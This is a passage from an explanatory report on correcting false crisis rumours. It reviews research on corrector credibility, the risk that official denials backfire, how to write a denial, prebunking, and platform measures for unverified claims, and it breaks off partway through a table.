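Several experiments suggest that seeming honest helps a corrector more than seeming knowledgeable. Bordia, Difonzo and Schulz (2000), in *Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure*, found that a denial reduced belief in a rumour, and anxiety about it, more when people saw the denial's source as honest. The source's "appropriateness", a combination of knowledge and status, had no effect on average, but denials reduced belief most when the source rated highly on both honesty and appropriateness.

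Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, studied the continued influence effect, the tendency of a false claim to keep influencing people's reasoning after it has been corrected. In the first of their two experiments, 53 students read news stories in which the source of the correction was high or low in expertise and, separately, in trustworthiness. Across both experiments, trustworthiness made a correction more effective, but expertise did not. Corrections from untrustworthy sources had no effect. Even corrections that participants rated as highly credible left a substantial part of the false claim's influence in place.

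Susmann and Wegener found a likely reason why a corrector's expertise seemed to make no difference in an earlier experiment by Guillory and Geraci. The false claim in that experiment was that a politician had taken a bribe, and two of the three "expert" correctors were the politician himself and his campaign manager. They knew the most about the case but also had the most to gain from a denial.

To separate the effects of expertise and trustworthiness, Susmann and Wegener told 226 people about a warehouse fire that reports had blamed on carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders. A police investigator then said there was no evidence of such materials. In some versions he had investigated hundreds of fires, and in others this was his first case. In half the versions he also owned a lot of stock in the company. His experience made the correction more believable, and reduced belief in the false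 claim, only when he owned no stock. A second experiment with 353 people gave similar results.

The evidence is mixed. Ecker and Antonio cite Walter and Tukachinsky's 2020 analysis of many experiments, in which the corrector's credibility made no significant difference to the continued influence effect. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, people who received no advance warning about misinformation believed the false claim more than the correction if the corrector was only an expert or only trustworthy. They believed the two about equally if the corrector was more fully credible. This second finding fits the additive result from the closure rumour better than it fits a simple ranking of honesty above expertise.

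When a false report says a chemical plant is leaking, the finding about vested interest is the important one. The operator knows more than anyone about its own tanks, but people may disregard its denial because they would expect one whether or not there was a leak. The operator can do more to correct the report by letting a fire crew bring in their own instruments than by putting forward a more senior engineer.

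Who speaks may also matter more to some people than to others. Bordia, Difonzo and colleagues simulated a rumour about an e-mail virus in three laboratory studies (*Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages*). They found that source credibility influenced participants who thought the subject affected them personally. They also found some support for denials that gave strong arguments in a reassuring tone. Residents within a mile of a reported leak are therefore likely to look harder at who is denying it than viewers in another country are.

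### Speakers who act against their own interest

If a vested interest makes a denial less credible, a denial that goes against the speaker's interest should be more credible. Suppose a company would deny a leak at its plant 95% of the time when there was none and 80% of the time when there was one. Its denial multiplies the odds that there is no leak by 95/80, or about 1.2. Suppose a group campaigning to close the plant would say publicly that there was no leak 40% of the time when there was none and 1% of the time when there was one. Its statement multiplies the odds by 40. The campaigners are less likely to speak than the company, but their statement is much stronger evidence. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the campaigners can find out whether there was a leak.

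Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested corrections from different sources on a real political rumour, that President Obama's 2010 health law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. He divided 1,701 American adults into five groups. A control group read nothing, a second read the rumour, and a third read the rumour with a correction drawing on the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The last two groups read the same correction with an added quotation from either a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman. Most Republicans opposed the law, so the senator was speaking against his party's interest.

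The table covers the 696 attentive participants who answered both at once and about a week later.

| What they read | Rejected the rumour at once | Rejected it a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 43% | 43% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 58% | 51% |
| The same, plus a Republican | 68% | 58% |
| The same, plus a Democrat | 61% | 53% |

The Republican's correction worked best among both Democrats and Republicans, which counts against the idea that people simply follow their own party. But the advantage is less certain than summaries of the study often suggest. In the larger group of 876 attentive participants, 69% rejected the rumour after the Republican's correction and 60% after the Democrat's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among all participants, including those who had skimmed the text, the figures were 58% and 54%. After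 a week, the differences between the five groups were no longer significant.

In a field experiment on Twitter, people without earlier contact with an account were no more likely to respond to its correction if it shared their politics. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) used automated accounts that looked like ordinary Democrats or Republicans to reply to people who had shared false political articles. Of 1,586 corrections, 1,456 got through. If the account had followed them and liked three of their posts the day before, people who shared its politics were 6.6 percentage points more likely to respond, but much of the increase consisted of arguing back. The study measured responses, not beliefs, so it does not contradict Berinsky.

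Most false crisis events, such as a reported bridge collapse, have no obvious party line. Once a rumour blames someone, it becomes useful to have the correction come from a person who would not be expected to defend the accused. If people say that the government is hiding an attack, an opposition leader who has seen the evidence can confirm the denial more convincingly than a second minister.

### Official accounts and the WestJet rumour

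Official accounts may go unnoticed when thousands of others are posting. *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason sometimes* (2016), a University of Washington paper by Cynthia Andrews, Kate Starbird and colleagues, examines two rumours that official accounts had denied.

On a Saturday afternoon in January 2015, flight-tracking websites picked up what looked like a hijacking code from a WestJet plane flying from Vancouver to Mexico. An instrument error on the ground probably caused it. None of the airline's communications staff were on duty, but a member of its social media team noticed the rumour from home after about 20 minutes. Over the next ten minutes, "breaking news" accounts and aviation enthusiasts spread it further, and it eventually produced more than 27,000 tweets.

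WestJet was nearly certain that the code was an error, but the plane was in its final descent and security rules barred the airline from contacting the crew. Staff debated waiting five minutes for confirmation but decided to "get it out now". They tweeted a denial and confirmed it in a second tweet five minutes later. Chatter fell rapidly after the two tweets and was back to normal within a couple of hours. Denials eventually outnumbered tweets affirming the hijacking. Afterwards the airline wrote more template messages that its social media staff could post without a manager's approval.

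The other rumour arose during a hostage crisis in Sydney in December 2014. A radio host reported that federal police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a largely Muslim suburb, when officers were actually touring a mosque on a prearranged visit. Of 1,279 tweets about the raids, 38% affirmed them and 57% denied them. Nearly all the affirmations came in the first 80 minutes, and most traced back to five widely retweeted accounts. The police then posted a single denial. Tweets about the rumour rose to one a second, all denials and 90% retweets of the police, and the affirmations never returned in any number. Starbird told Government Technology that rumours receded after an official statement even when the account that posted it had few followers.

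The two cases show that people can listen to an official source, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose rumours that denials had ended. Tweet counts also do not record what people who read the rumours without tweeting believed. The WestJet rumour would have weakened anyway once the plane landed normally, whereas a rumour based on an AI-generated video of an attack has no such natural end.

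WestJet's gamble is not a good model for every agency. If "nearly certain" meant 95%, the denial fell short of the 99% required in the previous section's example. The airline could have posted just as quickly that the signal was probably an error, that it had no other sign of trouble, and that the plane was about to land.

### When the channel itself fails

At about 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an expert and widely trusted source. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within three minutes and had recovered almost completely by 1:13. Associated Press staff disowned the message from other accounts, and the White House press secretary said that the president was fine.

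In percentage terms, that fall was about four times as large as the Dow's fall during the Pentagon rumour of 2023. The comparison is rough, because an injured president is more serious news than smoke near the Pentagon, and the markets of 2013 and 2023 differed. But the larger fall followed a line of text from a trusted account, while the 2023 fall followed headlines from accounts with no official standing.

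A hijacked account can spread a false all-clear as easily as a false alarm. Let t be how many times likelier the real source is to issue a denial when the report is false than when it is true. Let c be the chance that an impostor controls the message and would issue the denial either way. If the impostor is as likely to post it as the real source would be when nothing had happened, the denial multiplies the odds that the report is false by:

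W = 1 / ((1 − c)/t + c)

If t is 100 and there is no risk of impersonation, W is 100. A 1% risk lowers W to about 50, and a 10% risk lowers it to about 9. At a 10% risk, W can never exceed 10, no matter how expert or honest the real source is. An agency with an excellent reputation may therefore gain more from securing its account than from improving its reputation.

An institution needs a second channel for corrections that the public already knows, because someone else may control the first. In January 2024 an intruder used the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to announce an approval of bitcoin funds that the agency had not yet given. The agency's chair, Gary Gensler, corrected it from his own account 15 minutes later.

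Verification badges once helped readers identify a source. By the time of the Pentagon image, anyone could buy Twitter's blue mark, and the grey mark for governments helps only readers who know the difference. When Twitter removed the old marks in April 2023, New York City's account posted that it was the authentic one, and an impostor with a handful of followers replied with the same claim. Readers could not tell from the two posts alone which account was real, but they could have followed the link from the city's own website. In the United States, a website address ending in ".gov" is more reliable than a badge because only verified public bodies can register one.

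Cloned voices threaten the private calls officials use to check reports. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. In July the Washington Post reported on a State Department cable about someone who had posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on Signal, a messaging app. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, using a display name that resembled a State Department e-mail address. In a false crisis event, a similar impostor could call a newsroom to "confirm" an attack or tell a fire department to stand down. Because a genuine-sounding voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling, the best defence is to hang up and ring back on a number obtained before the crisis.

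Alert systems that require senders to log in are harder to imitate, but they can fail in other ways. In November 2025, a ransomware attack disabled CodeRED, a commercial alert service used by many American towns and counties. The same month, the FCC warned that intruders had hijacked poorly secured radio equipment and broadcast emergency alert tones. The Hawaii missile alert also showed that a message from an authenticated sender can be false.

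### Choosing a corrector

Surveys give a rough idea of how much people trust different institutions before they issue a correction. In September 2025, 17% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. In a Gallup poll the same month, 28% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. Americans trust local institutions more. About two-thirds expressed trust in their local government in Gallup's polls of the early 2020s. In autumn 2025, Pew found that 70% had at least some trust in information from local news organisations, compared with 56% for national ones. A similar pattern appears in other countries. In the OECD's 2023 survey of 30 countries, 39% of people trusted their national government and 63% trusted the police.

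The percentages come from different questions, so they are not directly comparable. They also measure general attitudes. Someone who distrusts the federal government on taxes may still believe a federal earthquake monitor, and trust in the federal government tends to rise among supporters of whichever party holds the White House. A national average can also hide how much trust there is within the group that most needs the correction. The figures support letting a local service speak first when it has the facts, but they do not justify silence from a well-informed national agency.

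| Corrector | What it can know at first hand | Why people may doubt it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local responders | Whether crews or callers have found anything at the scene | Few people outside the area know them | Saying what crews saw, and when |
| National government | Military, intelligence and nationwide monitoring data | Partisanship, secrecy, its own possible fault | Evidence that outsiders can inspect |
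| News organisations | What their own reporters see | Low trust, and a habit of repeating one another | A reporter at the scene |
| Fact-checkers | The history and faults of an image | They seldom see the event, and often publish late | Links to each piece of evidence |
| The supposed victim | The state of its own site, plane or systems | It would gain from a denial | Access for an independent inspector |

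The local fire service is usually the best source for correcting a false report of an explosion at a named address, because it has crews nearby and little reason to hide a fire. Both were true of the Arlington fire department when it denied that there had been an explosion at the Pentagon. With a reported missile strike, local crews may see smoke without knowing its cause, and the government that knows the cause may be responsible and have reason to hide it.

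The supposed victim is often the only one who can answer at once, as WestJet was. It should respond but not expect its word to settle the matter. Holmes (2002) reports that, in a study of public relations professionals by DiFonzo and Bordia, enlisting a credible third party to deny a rumour was generally effective but not widely used. A company could arrange this in advance by agreeing with the local fire service on who would inspect its site after an alarm and who would publish the result.

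People may act on a false report even when they trust whoever corrects it. Bordia and DiFonzo (2013), in *Rumors during organizational change*, point out that people may act on a rumour they do not believe, in case it proves true. A depositor who trusts the regulator may still withdraw money from a bank because other depositors might not trust it. The corrector then needs to address the risk as well as the belief, for example by reminding depositors of a guarantee on their savings.

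### When several voices help

Berinsky's non-partisan correction quoted two national organisations. In the group of 876, adding a Democrat left rejection of the rumour at 60%, while adding a Republican raised it to 69%, though that gain was only marginally significant. People expected a Democrat to reject the rumour, and an extra speaker seems to help when the audience thinks that person could have said something else.

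A correction is also more credible when the speaker has checked the facts independently. During the Hawaii alert, Tulsi Gabbard had done so, and residents could compare her post with the state agency's. In Tehran in 2020, by contrast, several officials denied that a missile had hit flight 752, but they all answered to the same state, so their denials were not independent.

Identical wording is harmless when readers can see where it came from. The Sydney retweets spread a police statement under the police's own name, so readers could see that many accounts were repeating one source. Identical wording looks staged when separate organisations post the same sentence as if each had written it. Readers have reason to be suspicious, because the accounts behind the Louisiana chemical hoax also falsely appeared to belong to many people. No experiment described here tested how people react to matching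 denials, so these points are inferred from how copying weakens evidence.

Agencies that need to give consistent corrections can share facts instead of a script. If a false report claimed that a bridge had collapsed, they would agree on the bridge's name, the time of the inspection and its result. The railway could then say that its engineers found no damage at 14:35, the police could say that the road has stayed open, and a local newspaper could say that its reporter has just walked across. An organisation with nothing to add can repost one of these messages and name its source.

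## When official denials backfire

An agency may hesitate to deny a report it has found to be false, because many people believe that denials make rumours stronger. People use "backfire" to describe at least five different outcomes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Outcome | What goes wrong | What a study would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Belief backfire | People believe the false claim more strongly after the correction | Higher belief than among similar people who saw no correction |
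| Familiarity | The denial repeats the claim, which later seems true because it is familiar | Higher belief some time later, when memory of the denial has faded |
| New attention | People first hear of the report from its denial | More people discussing or acting on the report than if nobody had denied it |
| Lost trust | People think less of the institution that issued the denial | Lower trust than if the institution had stayed silent |
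| General doubt | People start to doubt true reports as well | Lower belief in accurate news |

A denial can draw attention to a false report without making more people believe it. For example, it might convince every reader that a bridge is still standing, yet prompt thousands of them to search for the fake video of its collapse.

### Stronger belief in the false claim

The idea of belief backfire comes mainly from an experiment in Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some students' version also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. All the students then rated how strongly they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed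 them just before American forces arrived.

Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% with it. Among the other 97 students, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler argued that distrust of the press could not easily explain the conservatives' answers, because people who simply distrusted the correction would have ignored it. They suggested that these students had mentally argued against the correction and ended up with a firmer view.

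The result was statistically significant, but it depends on very few people. The percentages are consistent with 6 of 19 conservatives agreeing without the correction and 9 of 14 with it, or with 7 of 22 and 7 of 11. If three fewer of the conservatives who saw the correction had agreed, the 64% would have been about 40%. Weighting the two political groups by size gives overall agreement of roughly 25% without the correction and 26% with it, so even here the correction did not noticeably mislead readers as a whole.

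Nyhan and Reifler ran a second version of the experiment in 2006. *Processing political misinformation* (2017) reports that this time the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. It backfired only among those who rated Iraq the most important problem facing the country.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) then tested for belief backfire on a much larger scale, with five experiments and more than 10,100 people. They corrected politicians' misleading statements on 52 polarised issues, chosen because backfire seemed most likely there, and found no backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved the accuracy of liberals' beliefs on 85% of issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%. Poynter (2016), reporting when the study covered 36 issues, mentions one backfire, again over Iraqi weapons,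 which did not occur when the same correction was worded more simply.

Measurement error may explain many of the reported backfire effects. In a review of the literature, *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) found backfire in 37% of cases where researchers had measured belief with a single question, but in only 8% of those where they had used several. Answers to a single question vary by chance. Suppose someone who usually rates their belief in a claim at 3 out of 10 happens to choose 1 just before reading a correction. If the correction has no effect and they choose 3 afterwards, it will seem to have backfired.

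In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in two experiments with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated 21 false claims, and about half the participants read a correction after each one. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. No claim backfired more among people who had read corrections than among those who had not. The less consistently uncorrected people rated a claim, the more often it seemed to backfire, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between consistency and apparent backfire. Apparent backfire did not depend on how important a claim was to people or how strongly they had believed it.

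Nyhan has changed his view too. In *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence* (Nyhan, 2024), he refers readers to his later article, "Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions".

Most false crisis events should be even less prone to belief backfire than the Iraq question, since few people's politics depend on whether a bridge has collapsed. A rumour that blames a hated group for an attack is closer to the cases that concerned Nyhan and Reifler, but Wood and Porter's results are reassuring there too. A correction is much more likely to go unnoticed than to backfire. Martel and colleagues cite a study in which Twitter users ignored 73% of the corrections from other users.

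### Familiarity and what remains after a correction

People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A denial such as "there was no explosion at the Pentagon" pairs "explosion" with "Pentagon" again. Some researchers therefore feared that readers would remember the claim and forget the "no", and advised against repeating false claims in corrections.

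The main evidence that corrections can backfire was an unpublished study of a "myths versus facts" flyer about the flu vaccine. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes how readers of the flyer remembered many of the myths as facts half an hour later, and viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who had not seen it. Another team later tested the same flyer against other formats, measuring what people knew beforehand and a week afterwards. The "myths versus facts" format reduced misconceptions most, and a version that gave only the facts did worst. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) repeated another experiment that had reported backfire, using several questions for each outcome and a follow-up after a week, and did not find the effect either.

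Ecker and colleagues tested corrections in the hardest case, when people learn of a false claim only from its correction. They chose obscure claims in the style of social media posts and corrected them with only the word "FALSE" and a red cross. In the first of three experiments, people who had seen only the corrections relied on the false claims more a week later than people who had seen nothing. The second experiment, with 939 people, did not reproduce this result. Its average belief ratings for the false claims show how the effects of the claim and the correction changed over a week.

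| What people had seen | Belief when tested at once | Belief a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the claim nor the correction | 4.29 (tested once) | |
| The claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| The correction only | 2.37 | 3.99 |
| The claim, then the correction | 1.92 | 3.82 |

The correction alone sharply lowered belief in the claims at first. A week later, its readers believed the claims about as much as people who had never heard of them, so the benefit had worn off but the correction had not backfired. People who had seen only the uncorrected claims believed them more than anyone else after a week. For them, a denial would have been well worth issuing, even though it would have repeated the claims.

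In the third experiment, participants memorised either a simple or a complicated pattern of dots while they read the corrections. A week later, the corrections had reduced reliance on the false claims among those given the simple pattern, but had neither reduced nor increased it among those given the complicated one. Frightened people trying to reach their families may similarly take in little of a denial, though the experiment tested distraction and not fear.

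Distrust may be an exception. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) found no backfire either immediately after a correction or a week later. In a further experiment, a correction increased reliance on the false claim when people were sceptical of the correction, but this appeared in open-ended answers and not on rating scales. The finding is worth testing again because a distrusted ministry denying an event nobody has heard of would be in roughly the same position.

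The continued influence effect is much better established. A person may believe a denial that a bridge was damaged and still avoid the bridge the next week, or mention its "problems" when the city proposes a new one. Ecker and colleagues explain that a reminder, such as the bridge's name, can bring the false story to mind automatically, while remembering the correction takes effort and may fail. A correction still helps if people rely on the false story less than they would have without it. Continued influence is therefore a reason to improve and repeat a denial, but not to withhold it.

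These experiments used short texts, often about trivia. People may remember a realistic video of a bridge collapse for longer than a line of text, but none of the experiments compared the two.

### New attention and four COVID-19 rumours

Like a holding statement, a denial can spread a report even if nobody believes the report. People who learn of a supposed explosion from the mayor's denial may call relatives, search for the footage or drive past the site. Experiments in which researchers control who sees what cannot measure this spread, because participants cannot pass the story on.

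Governments do consider this risk. *Addressing the "Elephant in the Room"* (2021), a thesis on China in the early months of COVID-19, describes officials who needed to give the public accurate information but feared spreading rumours by repeating them. It finds that they chose to refute rumours that had no political implications.

A second study of the same period seems at first to show a denial backfiring. In *COVID-19–Related Rumor Content, Transmission, and Clarification Strategies in China*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2021) collected online reports about four widely shared rumours and classified each report as spreading the rumour, correcting it or ambiguous. They then compared the period before the official refutation began with the period after its first hour.

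| Rumour | Share of reports spreading it, before | Share after | Number spreading it, before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuanghuanglian, a traditional remedy, prevents COVID-19 | 80.2% | 12.5% | 534 | 5,685 |
| The new virus is the SARS virus | 10.8% | 60.5% | 50 | 12,004 |
| A local government held back medical supplies meant for Hubei | 94.1% | 23.9% | 1,978 | 908 |
| Official figures count infected people without symptoms as diagnosed patients | 14.0% | 7.9% | 120 | 192 |

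The SARS rumour instead rose because a government spokesperson confirmed it by mistake at a press conference in Hubei on 9 February 2020. Within three hours of the start of the press conference, the number of reports spreading the rumour had grown from 41 to 15,767, almost all of the 15,902 that Ning and colleagues found.

The researchers had no record of when each refutation began, so they dated it to the first hour with more than 50 correcting reports. For the SARS rumour, that was between 9 and 10 p.m. on the day of the press conference, when 86 reports corrected the rumour and 3,848 spread it. The "after" period therefore begins in the middle of the surge the spokesperson had caused. This case shows the danger of mistaken official confirmations, but it provides no evidence that denials backfire.

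The three falls in share are also weaker evidence than they look. For the Shuanghuanglian rumour, the number of reports spreading it rose more than tenfold, and their share fell only because reports correcting it increased from 81 to 36,006. Only the rumour about medical supplies had fewer reports spreading it. The periods also differ in length, so the raw counts are not a fair comparison either.

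The dating rule also partly determines the result. Ning and colleagues chose a threshold of 50 correcting reports an hour because the number usually climbed steeply after that point, so the share of correcting reports was likely to rise whatever officials did. The study has no comparison group of rumours that officials left alone, and it misses posts that platforms had deleted. It also cannot detect new attention, because the counts do not measure how many readers first heard of a rumour from its refutation.

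*Wedging and Chilling* (Zhang and Gao, 2025) compared online behaviour just before and just after a Chinese government rebuttal during an episode of online activism. The rebuttal reduced sharing, especially by dissenters, but did not change what people believed. Zhang and Gao attribute this to a divided opposition and to the impression that the dominant opinion had turned against the dissenters. An agency that counts only posts could therefore wrongly conclude from a real fall in sharing that people had changed their minds.

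### Trust in the institution that denies the report

A denial can convince people that a rumour is false without repairing the damage the rumour has done to an institution's reputation. *A War of (Mis)Information* (Huang, 2017) reports two survey experiments on this, conducted in 2012 with 631 and 799 Chinese internet users. Some read rumours that reflected badly on the government, some read the same rumours with official rebuttals, and a control group read neither.

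After high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, a rumour claimed that the family of a foreign victim had received 30 million euros in compensation, while each Chinese victim's family got 915,000 yuan, or about $145,000. The government replied that it had treated every victim the same. In an article for Good Authority, Huang reports that the rumour strengthened people's belief that the government favours foreigners. The rebuttal made them less likely to believe the 30 million figure but did not convince them that the government treats everyone equally.

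The rumour had lowered trust and the rebuttal failed to restore it, so this is not quite a backfire. The figure was an example of something people already suspected, and disproving it did not remove the suspicion. Similarly, a government may persuade people that a video of soldiers firing on a crowd is fabricated without persuading them that its soldiers would never do such a thing.

Huang found that rebuttals could restore trust when they offered solid, vivid evidence or came from a well-known person whom the public saw as independent of the government. He adds that such rebuttals are hard to obtain, because rumours often concern matters that nobody can settle, and a critic who regularly defends the government soon stops looking independent. His participants were about 25 on average and lived under a government that controls much of the press, so audiences elsewhere may react differently.

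Angry replies to a denial are a poor measure of lost trust. In Ning and colleagues' study, 80.5% of comments on articles correcting the Shuanghuanglian rumour were negative, compared with 66.4% on articles spreading it. But people had rushed to buy the remedy after Xinhua, the state news agency, promoted it, and the corrections took away their hope that it would protect them. Readers could accept the correction and still be furious. The danger to trust is clearer when the denial itself is wrong. An experiment described by Big Think found that denials later proved false made Chinese participants less willing to believe the next denial.

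### Doubt that spreads to true reports

Each exposed forgery reminds people that convincing forgeries exist. Someone caught on genuine footage can exploit this by calling it fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals, then read invented responses in which the politicians either questioned whether the story was true or rallied supporters against their opponents.

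Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician among supporters of either party. Williamson notes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that the claims worked better than apologising or staying silent. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. In a further experiment, fact-checks could cancel the politician's gain.

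Video may not remain hard to dismiss as fake. Schiff and colleagues published their results before the current video generators existed, and people who know how good these tools are may doubt a clip more readily. A government accused of bombing a hospital could then dismiss the footage as AI-generated, an excuse that Iranian officials lacked when they denied shooting down flight 752. Responders may make that excuse more plausible by calling many videos fake, even when they are right.

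No direct evidence shows that accurate denials have this effect. In the same experiments, politicians' false claims of "fake news" did not lower general trust in the media, so one accurate statement about one picture seems unlikely to do so. Broad warnings are a greater concern. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) tested short videos that taught people to recognise manipulation techniques. Viewers became worse at recognising content that used no manipulation, felt less confident about detecting certain techniques and were more willing to share some manipulative posts. These unwanted effects were generally small and depended on the context.

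A small effect on true content can still outweigh a larger one on false content, because there is usually more true content. In the earlier example, an earthquake produces 10,000 clips, 200 of them fake. Suppose a warning to "beware of AI fakes" leads viewers to reject another 20% of the fakes and another 2% of the genuine clips. They would reject 40 more fakes but also 196 genuine clips, some of which might show people who need help. The percentages are invented, but the same problem arises whenever fakes are rare and the warning doesn't help people identify them.

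### How to write a denial

Common advice is to start with a fact people can check, show the evidence, explain what is wrong with the fake, and repeat the false claim only once. For the bridge in the earlier holding statement, a denial along these lines might read:

> 14:40. Harbour Bridge is undamaged and open again. Our engineers finished inspecting it at 14:35, and you can see it live on our traffic camera. A picture said to show the bridge in ruins is false. The bridge in the picture has three towers, but Harbour Bridge has only two.

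An official denial should start with the fact, mainly because many people read only the headline. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' 2020 review advises against stating the false claim in a headline and correcting it in smaller print below. The evidence on what people remember, however, does not favour putting the fact first. The review mentions preliminary findings that stating the false claim and then two facts may work better than a "truth sandwich", which puts the claim between two statements of the truth. But a phone notification may cut off everything after the first sentence, so in an emergency that sentence has to be useful by itself.

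Official denials should show evidence. Huang's results support this, at least where trust is at stake. Chen and Lu (2024) studied how Chinese authorities debunk rumours on the social network Weibo. They found that people rated a message as more credible if it described the rumour in detail and gave evidence against it. Messages were also rated as more credible if they announced punishment for those who had spread the rumour. Agencies elsewhere should be wary of announcing punishments, since Zhang and Gao's results suggest that official pressure can quieten people without convincing them.

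Corrections may last longer when they explain why a claim is wrong. Ecker and colleagues' one-word corrections had lost most of their effect within a week. The corrections in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' 2022 experiments, which averaged 60 words and included two or three sentences of explanation and a reputable source, still reduced belief three weeks later. This comparison is only suggestive because the claims and participants differed. The explanations in the longer corrections told readers why the claim was wrong, but not who had invented it or how. For example, a correction of the claim that Marmite, a British spread, is mostly meat explained that it comes from yeast.

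The number of towers is therefore more useful in a denial than the name of the image generator, and the agency does not need to find out how someone made the picture before issuing one. It should not guess either. If officials call the picture AI-generated and it turns out to be an old photograph of another bridge, their denial will itself contain a false statement.

A denial should repeat the false claim once so that readers know which report the agency is denying. "Rumours circulating online are untrue" doesn't tell them. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of ten studies in which repeating the claim made no significant difference to how well the correction worked. In some later experiments, repeating it just before the correction helped. One explanation is that people who have both versions in mind notice the contradiction and update their beliefs. Further repetition within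 the same message makes the claim more familiar for no clear benefit. The agency can still issue the denial several times, because multiple corrections have worked better than one.

None of these experiments tested whether a denial should include the false picture. If people need to see it to recognise the rumour, the agency can write "false" across the middle so that nobody can crop the label out and share the rest. The 2022 experiments suggest that three or four plain sentences are enough, so the agency doesn't need to delay a denial while someone designs a graphic.

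### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim, or a common way of misleading them, before they come across it. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues used an AI model to help write such warnings from a fixed template, so that a team could quickly adapt them to a new rumour. In a test on 4,293 registered American voters, the warnings reduced belief in specific election myths across party lines, and the effect was still present a week later.

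That result seems to conflict with Brashier and colleagues' experiments, in which a "false" tag had little effect if people saw it before the headline. The difference may lie in the explanation, which also matters more than the label in denials. Readers can apply a reason to a claim they see later, but a bare tag is of little use to them before they've read the claim.

Election myths are easier to prebunk than emergencies because they tend to recur. Nobody can warn the public about a bridge collapse that a forger has yet to invent. But some false crisis events follow a pattern. After the earthquakes in Lancashire and Queensland, false pictures showed damaged bridges, so a railway could publish a notice soon after the next tremor:

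> We are inspecting bridges after tonight's earthquake. False pictures of damaged bridges have followed earlier earthquakes. We will list every closure on our website. If you see damage yourself, call us.

This notice follows most of the rules for a denial. It starts with something the railway is doing, names the expected claim once and tells people where to check. It offers no evidence that any particular bridge is safe, because there is none yet. The last sentence guards against general doubt by saying that the railway still wants to hear about real damage. No experiment has tested such a notice during an emergency, and the European results are a reason to check whether it makes people slower to report real damage.

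### Which risks should delay a denial

Once an agency is sure enough of the facts, the fear that a denial will strengthen belief in a false claim, or make the claim more familiar, is no reason to delay. The concern about familiarity calls only for a clear message that doesn't keep repeating the claim. Waiting is also harmful, because people become more likely to believe an uncorrected claim as it becomes familiar.

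As with a holding statement, new attention can justify holding back a public denial only while few people have heard the report. Suppose E people have seen it, and a denial would reach a share r of them and change the minds of a share g of those it reaches. It would also reach M people who had not heard the report, a share q of whom would end up believing it. Judged by belief alone, the denial does more good than harm when:

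E × r × g > M × q

If r is 10%, g is 30% and q is 1%, a denial that reaches 100,000 new people is worthwhile only once about 33,000 people have seen the report. A reply posted under the original rumour might reach only 2,000 new people, so it would be worthwhile once about 670 had seen the report. These figures are illustrative, and q may be close to zero, since Ecker and colleagues found that corrections seldom left new audiences more misinformed. But the calculation omits people who act on a report without believing it, so it could understate the harm of publicity.

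When few people have seen a false report, an agency therefore usually does better to reply where it is circulating and keep a public denial ready in case it spreads. If people are already acting on the report, the agency should answer them at once, however few they are.

Distrust of the agency is a reason to change who speaks and what evidence they show. It justifies delaying a denial only if an independent inspector can report within minutes, and even then the agency can first publish what it has checked itself. If the agency is unsure of the facts, it should still issue a holding statement.

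The risk of creating general doubt affects only how an agency should word its denial. "This picture does not show Harbour Bridge" helps readers judge one picture, while "do not trust videos you see online" may lead them to ignore the next genuine one. When the agency later confirms a real emergency, it should also give the time of the inspection and a link to the camera, so that people can check its confirmations as easily as its denials.

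## What platforms can do while a claim is unverified

Unlike an agency that issues a denial, a platform controls the channel that carries the report, and its staff can limit a post's spread without deciding whether it is true. They can ask users to pause before resharing, stop recommending the post to strangers, attach a label or note, apply the same measures to copies, withhold the poster's earnings, or take the post down. If the emergency is real, each of these does some harm, from delaying a warning by a few seconds to preventing people from seeing it.

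### How sure a platform needs to be

Let p again be the probability that the report is false. B is the harm a measure prevents if the report is false, and H is the harm it does if the report is true. A measure is better than doing nothing when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means:

p > H / (H + B)

The values of B and H in the table are invented. One unit is the harm a false report does when nobody answers it, as in the holding-statement example.

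| Measure | B | H | Better than doing nothing when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking users to pause before they reshare | 0.2 | 0.02 | 9% |
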